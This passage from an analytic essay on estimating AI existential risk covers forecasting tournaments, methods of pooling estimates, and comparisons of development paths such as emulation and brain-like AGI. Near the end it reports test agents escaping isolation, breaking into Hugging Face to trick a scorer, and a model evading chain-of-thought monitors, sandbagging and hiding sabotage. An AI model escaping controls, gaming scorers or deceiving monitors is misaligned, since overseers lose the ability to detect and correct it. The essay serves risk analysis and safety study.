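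In a final survey, each side could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the worried group thought survival would require many things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares have the same dispute about which outcome to split into premises. Two months of discussion between the two groups didn't settle it.

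The project did clarify the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, and thought killing everyone would remain hard even for advanced AI.

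The question's wording made that last doubt unusually important. An outcome counted only if humanity went extinct, or if the world's population stayed below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Billions of people living comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count, though that could satisfy Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

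Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

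Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect to change her mind easily. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate above 1%, her present estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1%. The two groups also cared about different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of harmful power-seeking. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, notes that it never asked how people would respond if several of these questions came out the same way, so several answers together might close more of the gap than any single one.

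We can't use past accuracy to decide which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Even a clear difference would have shown only which group was better at forecasting three years ahead.

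### Disagreement among people who are worried

Estimates also differ widely among people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security and agreed to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

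The question covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. People usually attend such a meeting because they already think the danger is serious, so the sample is also far from neutral. One critic guessed that the kind of people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much worried people disagree than of how worried everyone should be.

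Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation. Definitions probably mattered more. Some respondents didn't count a future in which humans deliberately hand over to AI successors that share their values, and one thought permanent disempowerment might leave a future with plenty of value. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about his last premise for similar reasons. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because an uncorrected system's values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours, and Tarsney thought humans might be disempowered in cases where they ought to have handed over power anyway.

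Skilled forecasters don't reliably give low estimates either. Eleven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes before APS systems. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and the five members who hadn't been closely involved in it before joining Samotsvety gave a combined 14%. With so few people, we can't tell whether the others gave higher estimates because they had learned more about the risk or because they had absorbed their friends' opinions.

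### Pooling the answers

The method used to pool a group's estimates into a single number matters a great deal. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave figures for all six premises. We can multiply each reviewer's six figures and pool the products, or pool the figures for each premise and then multiply. Either way, we can pool with the ordinary average, the median or the geometric mean of the odds.

| Method | All nine reviewers | Without Thorstad |
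|---|---|---|
| Average of the products | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Median of the products | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of the products' odds | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Average for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each premise, then multiply | 4.6% | 10.1% |

The nine reviewers' answers give different overall figures depending on how they are combined, and the highest figure is more than eight times the lowest. Multiplying the median answers for each premise gives a higher figure than taking the median of the reviewers' individual products. For the superforecasters, it gave a lower one.

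The average of the products is the right choice for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to have the correct probabilities. Two pessimistic reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, account for 73% of it. Averaging each premise across reviewers before multiplying halves the result, because it ignores that the same two reviewers gave high figures for almost every premise. Bates's simulation ignored this too, by drawing each answer separately.

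We can average premise by premise without this loss if we weight each reviewer's estimate by the probability he gives to all the earlier premises holding. Thorstad puts the chance that the first four premises all hold below 0.005%. The pooled figure for disempowerment is conditional on those four premises, so his 0.5% should get almost no weight in it. With these weights, the pooled probability of disempowerment is 74% instead of 53%, and the six pooled figures again multiply to 11.2%.

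Very low answers pull down a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. Leaving out Thorstad quadruples the geometric mean of the products' odds but raises their ordinary average by only an eighth. To limit this effect, Samotsvety discarded the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean. Doing the same with the nine reviewers' products gives 3.6%.

It may be better not to pool estimates at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting two numbers called belief and plausibility. In its example, you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because one side certainly has one, and the plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could.

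Ranges like these can overlap even when one probability is certainly higher than the other. Suppose a second die is identical to the first, except that one of the sides known to be blank has a star instead. Its range is 2/6 to 5/6, which overlaps with the first die's range of 1/6 to 4/6. But the second die is certainly more likely to show a star, because the unknown sides are the same on both. An estimator who reports a separate range for each paradigm should therefore also say which unknown facts the paradigms share.

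### Agreeing on a ranking while disagreeing about the level

As the worked example showed, changing a probability that both paradigms share affects the difference between their risks but not the ratio. The table replaces the 40% for disempowerment first with the superforecasters' 5% and then with Kokotajlo's 95%.

| Disempowerment under both paradigms | Risk under A | Risk under B | Difference | Ratio |
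|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99% | 0.36% | 0.63 points | 2.77 |
| 40% | 7.9% | 2.85% | 5.05 points | 2.77 |
| 95% | 18.8% | 6.8% | 12.0 points | 2.77 |

If choosing B meant giving up benefits worth as much as a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, someone who puts the probability of disempowerment at 5% would choose A, while people who put it at 40% or 95% would choose B.

People can also agree on the ratio while disagreeing about several premises, provided they agree on the proportion by which B lowers each premise's probability. Suppose Kokotajlo and Garfinkel both accepted the ratios in the worked example and treated their own figures as estimates for A. Kokotajlo's risk would be 57% under A and 20% under B, and Garfinkel's would be 1.35% and 0.49%. The difference between A and B would be 36 points for Kokotajlo and 0.9 points for Garfinkel, but the ratio would be 2.77 for both.

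People who respond to the same evidence can still disagree about the ratio of A's risk to B's. Suppose everyone accepts that B's systems are easier to inspect, and that this halves the odds of the alignment premise. Thorstad's probability for that premise falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, so he thinks A is twice as dangerous as B. The ratio is 1.85 for Garfinkel (15% to 8%), 1.25 for Kokotajlo (75% to 60%), and only 1.05 for Soares, who started at 95%. All four consider B safer, but the ratio is smaller for those who started with higher probabilities. In absolute terms, though, Kokotajlo's estimate of total risk falls more than Garfinkel's, by 11 percentage points compared with 0.6.

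Adding risk that the premises don't cover lowers the ratio between the two paradigms' risks most for the optimists. An extra 2% risk under both paradigms cuts the ratio from 2.77 to 2.6 for Kokotajlo and from 2.77 to 1.35 for Garfinkel.

Some evidence, though not about paradigms, suggests that people who disagree widely about the level of risk can disagree less about the ratio between two risks. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figures were about six and eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the two groups' ratios of catastrophe to extinction were closer, at 4 for the experts and 5.6 for the superforecasters.

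The later project gave a less encouraging result. The worried group's medians were 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years and 20% for existential catastrophe, a ratio of 1.6. The sceptics' medians were 1% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 8. The ratios differed because the groups disagreed about how hard it would be to kill the survivors, which is what separates the two outcomes.

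### When the ranking itself is in dispute

The same thing happens to a comparison between paradigms if people disagree about how the paradigm affects a premise's probability. Someone might object that B's specialised programs will form an APS system once developers connect them, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive, and so put incentives at 80% under B as well. If she also thinks that inspecting the parts reveals little about the objectives of the whole, she may raise alignment under B from 30% to 60%. Her estimate of the risk is then 9.1% under B and 7.9% under A, which makes A the safer paradigm. With incentives at 80%, B is riskier than A if its alignment figure is above 52%.

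This kind of dispute is easy to miss in a survey that asks for one set of figures. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about alignment and disempowerment, which both depend on how developers build the systems. But the reviewers didn't give separate answers for different paradigms, so we can't tell from their figures whether they would rank the paradigms by risk in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about both paradigms and calculate the difference and ratio between each person's estimates before pooling the answers.

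The pooling rule matters again if the respondents don't all favour the same paradigm. Suppose one person puts the risk at 40% under A and 20% under B, while another puts it at 1% under A and 2% under B. Their ratios of A's risk to B's are 2 and 0.5, with a geometric mean of 1, which suggests that the choice of paradigm doesn't matter. But their average risks are 20.5% under A and 11% under B. A decision maker who thinks each person is equally likely to be right should choose B, because choosing A raises the risk by 20 percentage points if the first person is right and lowers it by only one if the second is.

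Using different experts for each paradigm would be worse than either rule. With the figures above, if Garfinkel estimated the risk under A and Kokotajlo the risk under B, their answers would be 1.35% and 20%. B would look about 15 times as dangerous as A, although both men in that example think A is nearly three times as dangerous as B. Survey designers could easily make this mistake by asking machine-learning researchers about language models and neuroscientists about brain emulation.

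## Published comparisons of risk across development paths

Several writers have directly compared ways of building AI, but most argue that one is safer without estimating by how much. Many early comparisons were between brain emulation and AI that programmers design from scratch.

### Two workshops on emulation

Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. Salamon gives some reasons for this view. People already know a lot about human psychology, which would help them choose whom to emulate and design institutions that give emulations good incentives. Emulations are also software, so many fast copies could monitor later AI systems that are less like humans.

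The Singularity Institute, which later became Soares's institute, held a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit and asked participants for probabilities. The group gave roughly a 14% chance of a "win" if AI designed from scratch came first, whether or not its designers had aimed to make it safe. Commenters quote the workshop's report in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

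This is a rare example of a published probability that depends on the paradigm, but it is hard to compare with Carlsmith's figures. One commenter wondered whether a win included partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and little else. If only an excellent future counted as a win, the remaining 86% would include many outcomes that Carlsmith wouldn't call catastrophes. The figure is also an overall judgement, so it doesn't show whether the participants were worried about alignment or about how people would respond to a dangerous system.

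The group's best guess was that humanity shouldn't speed up emulation. The deciding reason was that emulation research would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report called this a tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were closely balanced, and acknowledged that the exercise had many shortcomings. A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning counts against speeding up AI designed from scratch, and another commenter agreed.

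The 2009 and 2011 conclusions are compatible. The 2009 poll was about which kind of AI would be safer if it came first, while the 2011 group was deciding which research to encourage. That decision also depends on when each paradigm would arrive and which other paradigms the research would help.

### Bostrom's second transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another reason for caution, which Eth (2017) summarises in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. The structure of the brain limits what an emulation can do, so AI designed from scratch should eventually become more powerful. If emulation comes first, people will still face a dangerous transition to designed AI later, whereas if designed AI comes first and goes well, the main danger will have passed even if emulations follow.

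We can write this argument as a formula. Let e be the risk from emulation itself, s the risk from designed AI that arrives after emulation, and d the risk from designed AI that arrives first. If designed AI is certain to follow emulation, the total risk when emulation comes first is

e + (1 − e) × s.

If emulation doesn't make the later transition safer, then s equals d, and putting emulation first adds e × (1 − d) to the risk. Emulation is the better first step only if s is below (d − e) / (1 − e). Neither Bostrom's argument, as Eth presents it, nor Eth's reply gives values for e, s or d.

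Eth thinks e would be fairly low. An emulation would have human values to the extent that the original person did, and psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen it for antisocial tendencies. Even an unsafe emulation would probably not take over at once, since billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over. The brain's messy structure would also make it harder for an emulation to improve itself quickly, giving people more time to stop it.

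*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts part of this. It says that an emulation is, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, and that one might have a good chance of ending the danger from unaligned AI. But an emulated person who could modify her own mind and think very fast would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, so e might not be small.

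Eth expects most of the danger to come from s, and his main argument is that emulations would reduce it. Emulations of intelligent and ethical researchers could work on alignment much faster than biological humans and give a learning system far more examples of human judgement. Eth says that if such a team couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

Much of this depends on the society the emulations live in. Eth draws on *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson predicts an economy run by emulations. Hanson expects most of them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, and offers weaker evidence that they would also coordinate better. But he also expects fiercer economic competition, and employers would choose which minds to copy based on profit rather than ethics. Eth acknowledges that competition could lead companies to neglect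 safety in a race to build designed AI.

The LessWrong commenters disagreed about the same point. One argued that a careful group needs a large lead because safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and that a group controlling emulation could have that lead and no strong reason to rush into building anything more powerful. Another replied that emulation would also give careless developers extra thinking time, so s would fall only if the careful group got most of the emulations, which he thought unlikely.

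### A ranking of three paths

Eth also considers a third path, brain-inspired AI that emulation research might produce by accident. Bostrom thought this would be the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align, and unlike an emulation, it would lack a person's compassion and other values.

Eth combines these effects in a J-shaped graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first because a more brain-like system is messier, then rises steeply near full emulation because a very close copy has human values. The graph has no numerical scale, so it shows how the three paths rank but not the difference or ratio between their risks.

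Eth's proposed rule still requires only a ranking of the paths by risk. He would speed up emulation if that made emulation more likely to come first and designed AI less likely, without making brain-inspired AI more likely. Probability would then move only from more dangerous paths to safer ones, so overall risk would fall regardless of how much the paths differ in risk. If brain-inspired AI also became more likely, we would need to know the size of those differences. Eth thinks tiny probes that can record activity inside brain cells might meet his conditions, since emulation probably requires them and brain-inspired AI probably doesn't.

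The J-curve has become harder to apply since 2017. Language models aren't close copies of any brain, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If that gives them some human values, a system's place on the graph depends on more than its similarity to a brain.

### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Interest in emulation has revived as people have come to expect AGI sooner. According to the description of the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, some people are considering whether much faster progress could allow software based on human brains to be developed before unaligned AGI.

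A 2026 assessment concludes that human brain emulation is very unlikely to arrive before AGI, which its author expects within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. At the time of writing, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal was of a worm. It could reproduce basic movements but couldn't learn, and it didn't represent any individual worm. The author thinks that even with superintelligent help, emulating a human would take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year, because researchers would still have to prepare and scan brain tissue and test the method on mice.

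The 2026 assessment also casts doubt on how much early emulations could reduce s. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think at about 1,000 times human speed. The assessment puts the limit for the first ones at about five times human speed, and estimates that running one at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. These calculations are rough, some were made largely by a language model, and they describe early emulations rather than the mature economy Hanson had in mind. But early emulations are the relevant ones if designed AI is about to arrive or already has.

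Eth and the 2026 author also disagree about how much errors in the copy matter. Eth thinks small mistakes may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. The 2026 author agrees that moment-to-moment thinking is robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But learning and personality seem more delicate. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a small genetic difference in one enzyme can affect them. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might talk like the original person at first and gradually become someone else. If so, screening it at the start would be a poor way to predict its behavior months later.

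The author thinks the case for emulation is strongest in a world that has agreed to stop developing more advanced AI, and gives about a 1% chance that such a ban happens and emulations are useful under it. None of this directly changes the risk if emulation comes first, but it means emulation is unlikely to come first. If it did, the reason could be an effective ban or slow progress in other kinds of AI.

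### Models of the routes to catastrophe

Some researchers have tried to map the whole route from building an AI to a catastrophe, including points where the paradigm can make a difference. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree, the kind of diagram Fischhoff and colleagues used for cars that wouldn't start. They consider only AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself or building better successors.

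In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires an AI that has enough of an advantage to dominate the world and that acts unsafely. Each of these depends on three conditions, so six must hold in all. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest matches in Carlsmith's chain. These matches are an interpretation, since Barrett and Baum wrote before Carlsmith.

| Condition in the fault tree | Nearest premise in Carlsmith's chain |
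|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | Feasibility |
| People build an AI that can begin the process | Incentives |
| Containment fails | Harm and disempowerment |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Alignment |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | Alignment |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

Barrett and Baum treat each condition as either true or false. They give no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have taken much more research. Anyone adding probabilities would first have to choose an order for the conditions. An AI with unsafe goals has more reason to escape, which makes containment more likely to fail. An estimator who considers goals first should therefore give containment failure a higher probability than one who starts with containment.

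The second condition in Barrett and Baum's model accounts for the kind of AI, because it covers the ways a project could build a self-improving system. Two alternatives to ordinary AI agents appear elsewhere in the model, as safety measures that could keep containment from failing. One is an "oracle" that can only answer questions. The other is brain emulation, which might help humans keep up with AI, though Barrett and Baum warn that it could arrive too late or that enhanced humans could build unsafe AI themselves. The model can therefore represent how emulation changes the risk from another kind of AI, an effect Bostrom and Eth disagree about.

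Barrett and Baum's model also treats safety measures as choices rather than as events to forecast, so it is better suited to estimating risk under choice than a chain built only from observed conditions. But its last step differs from Carlsmith's catastrophe premise, because they assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself.

Eth later worked on a broader model with the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) group. The group's 2022 report connects different paths to advanced AI with questions about how quickly it improves, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, which kinds of safety research help, and how people might lose control. The software can accept probabilities, but the report mainly explains how the questions fit together. This structure suits comparisons between paradigms because one path can affect several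 later questions. The model's size makes estimation harder, since every extra connection needs another conditional probability.

### Brain-like AGI and language models

More recently, researchers have compared language models with systems that might replace them. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects a shift to what he calls brain-like AGI. Such a system would use the learning methods that let humans invent things and carry out long projects, but it would not copy a particular brain and might not have human drives. He thinks it would be much more dangerous than the language models of mid-2025.

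He argues that a language model gets its abilities in pretraining, by learning to produce what a person would write in a similar context. It picks up kind and honest behaviour along with them, because people who behave well in written text usually aren't hiding a plan to betray someone. A brain-like system would also watch people, but would learn only facts from them. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Its wants would depend on the rewards its programmers had chosen.

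Byrnes illustrates this with invented odds of solving a hard mathematical problem. An untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Counted in powers of ten, pretraining provides about 95% of the improvement, a little less than the 99% he attributes to it. Counting this way favours pretraining, but the step from 1% to 30% may matter more to a user than all the earlier ones, and could also matter more to the model's motives.

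He thinks the danger grows at that step. Training on feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that acts nice until it gets a chance to betray people. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards whatever works, including cheating. A brain-like system would get all its motives from reinforcement learning, so it would have no human-like niceness to lose. Byrnes therefore expects such systems to have two serious problems that Carlsmith also describes: faulty proxies, and penalties that teach a system only to avoid getting caught.

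Such a system would also be harder to check, because it would keep learning after release. If it had spent six months planning a company, a weaker AI checking one of its decisions would have to learn most of what it had learned, and Byrnes thinks this could corrupt the checker too.

Byrnes has some hope for brain-like AGI. Carlsmith and others use evolution to show how training can produce the wrong goals, but evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, by producing drives such as hunger that then shaped what people learned to want. Byrnes thinks programmers could write an AI's drives directly, which would remove one of the two steps. He believes a fairly simple set of rules in the human brain produces compassion, and that researchers might find something similar for AI, though nobody has yet. A summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a 2026 revision of a series on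 the subject, says that recent AI progress hasn't resolved the problem.

Byrnes rejects the conclusion that developers should stay with language models. He doubts that language models can reach AGI. If they can, he thinks they would do so by relying more on reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove the reasons for trusting them now. He also expects that they would then invent brain-like AGI, a version of Bostrom's second transition.

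The last of these points matters most for a comparison. Byrnes argues that today's language models are safer than future brain-like systems, but estimating paradigm-specific risk requires comparing the two kinds of system once both have reached the APS level. By his account, the difference in risk would then be smaller, and he does not estimate it. He calls it bizarrely optimistic to put the overall chance of catastrophe at 50% or less, but his pessimism is mostly about brain-like AGI, because he expects it to arrive.

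The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on Byrnes's post that he expects many alignment techniques to work for both kinds of AI. His examples were human feedback, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and controls on untrusted systems. He agreed that the two kinds could differ a lot in how hard they are to align, but thought a new paradigm would probably develop gradually and might include language models as components.

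Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about warning time. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, after very little further research and on cheap hardware. Greenblatt expects weaker and less efficient versions to come first, which would run on huge numbers of chips and be useful for some work. He also thinks developers would add imitation of humans to a brain-like system because it would help. Byrnes doubts it would help, comparing it to a person who would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever she heard.

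If Greenblatt is right, people would have more time to notice failures, fewer organisations could run the first dangerous systems, and the two paradigms would be harder to tell apart. For example, a hybrid system might get its knowledge from human text and its long-term plans from reinforcement learning. An estimator would have to decide which paradigm that system belonged to before comparing the risks.

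### Language agents and Scientist AI

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make and carry out plans, and stores its goals and plans in ordinary language. Developers can give it goals in words, which avoids some of the problems caused by badly chosen rewards, and people can read its plans.

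Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the chance of catastrophe as proportional to the difficulty of alignment. In a premise chain, this is true if changing the alignment premise leaves the later probabilities the same. But if language agents turned out to be hard to align, their written plans may have hidden what the model was doing, so people would be less likely to notice the danger in time. A language agent trained heavily by reinforcement learning would also lose some of the advantages Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe.

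In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding AI agents altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, while tracking its uncertainty. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including safety research, or to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

This proposal doesn't fit Carlsmith's chain well. A system that makes no plans of its own isn't an APS system, so the first APS systems can't come from Scientist AI if it works as intended. As in the earlier example of a system that only answers scientific questions, much of the remaining risk would come from agents that other people build. Scientist AI could make those agents less attractive by doing much of the same work, or prevent them from causing harm. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly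 asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers, a problem it shares with Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

### What the arguments imply for the premises

None of these writers gave separate probabilities for Carlsmith's premises under each paradigm. The table is an interpretation of which premises their arguments, if correct, would make more or less likely. A dash means the argument gives no clear reason for a change.

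| Comparison | Incentives | Alignment | Harm | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation instead of designed AI | – | lower | lower | lower |
| Brain-inspired AI instead of designed AI | – | higher | – | – |
| Brain-like AGI instead of today's language models | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Language agents instead of agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning | – | lower | lower | – |
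| Scientist AI instead of agents | lower | – | lower | – |

Byrnes's claim that brain-like systems learn to pursue their own plans affects all four entries in its row. If he is wrong, most of them change together, so an estimator shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. The same applies to the emulation row if its advantages all depend on how accurate the copy is.

The table has no column for the catastrophe premise because these arguments have little bearing on it. Someone making an estimate might still lower that premise's probability for emulations, for the reasons Carlsmith mentions.

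The comparisons also use different baselines. Eth compares emulation with designed AI, Byrnes compares brain-like AGI with present language models, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with other trained agents. We can't combine their rankings to compare emulation with language agents, because the baselines and the assumed levels of ability differ. An estimator would have to assess the risk of catastrophe from every paradigm at the APS level and over the same number of years.

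Most of the arguments also leave out risks that the premises don't cover. In the economy Hanson describes, emulations do almost all the work that biological humans used to do, so biological humans could lose most of their influence even if no emulation ever sought power in a misaligned way. The emulation row would show lower risk on three premises, but the total risk from emulations could still be higher than from designed AI.

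## What the behaviour of existing systems can tell us about each premise

Language models are the only paradigm in these comparisons that people can already test at an advanced level. In 2026, developers and outside investigators published detailed accounts of how such models behave, which an estimator can use to revise her probabilities. From here on, paradigm A in the worked example stands for present methods, and B is still the hypothetical approach that combines specialised programs.

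### Which premises the evidence can reach

The incentives premise is the easiest to check, because we can see what companies build. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway and committed significant computing power to monitoring it. This supports Carlsmith's 80% estimate for incentives under present methods and might justify a higher one.

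The alignment premise is about APS systems, and existing models may not qualify as such. The behaviour of existing models is still evidence if later systems are trained similarly. For the harm premise, we can observe small-scale misbehaviour and how people react to it.

The disempowerment premise assumes that AI has already done enormous damage, so nobody has seen the situation it describes. The catastrophe premise is mostly about the value of a future without human control, and tests of language models have little bearing on that.

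### How evidence changes a premise

To update a premise, an estimator compares how probable the evidence would be if the premise were true with how probable it would be if the premise were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | premise true) / P(evidence | premise false).

She then multiplies the premise's odds by this ratio. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment equals odds of 2 to 3. Suppose an event had a 60% chance if the premise is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio is 2, so the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability 57%. If the other premises' probabilities stay the same, A's risk rises from 7.9% to 11.3%.

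The same assumptions determine what she should have concluded if the event hadn't happened. The chance of no event was 40% if the premise is true and 70% if it is false, so her estimate for the premise should have fallen from 40% to 28%, and A's risk to 5.5%. Someone who wouldn't have lowered her estimate after a year without the event can't consistently raise it much after the event happens.

### The Hugging Face break-in

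In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. These models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

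OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

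If the alignment premise is true, we would expect something like this from Carlsmith's worry about proxies. OpenAI compares the cheating to the boat race in which a system kept circling to hit the same targets. It also found that such cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and that training then reinforced it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on with it anyway.

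But the break-in could also have happened if the premise is false. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If measures this easy to apply work reliably, safe systems may not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Carlsmith also chose a figure as low as 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many problems before deployment, and testing did expose these.

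The incident's other details are also mixed evidence. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, and some that found the messages refused to join. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which makes the incident weaker evidence of the deliberate deception that Carlsmith fears. 93% of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR says many agents had impossible tasks. But people will also give deployed systems impossible tasks, so an estimator can't dismiss the test as artificial.

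A likelihood ratio of 2 seems defensible, but so do other values. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the alignment premise only to 44% and A's risk to 8.8%, while a ratio of 4 would raise them to 73% and 14.4%. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. The ratio should be close to 1 if OpenAI could trace the break-in to a few faulty training tasks and correct them, and well above 2 if the behaviour kept returning after each fix.

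### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring software checks these steps for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that this works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

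More capable models might well gain this kind of control whether or not alignment is hard, so the finding justifies only a small update, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2. The finding matters more because it makes other evidence less reliable. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models seriously misbehaved equally often.

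Detection probably doesn't drop that much in ordinary work, because most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to evade them. An estimator still needs to know how much the monitors miss before she counts the lower number of flags in A's favour.

### Automated alignment research

A study published by the AI company Anthropic points towards easier alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of much smaller models. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked its scores.

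Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, raising a score from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success), 82% for deception, 41% for power-seeking and 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), which was the lowest result. The methods also helped on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

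In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, worked on a version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic says the best method closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version it released.

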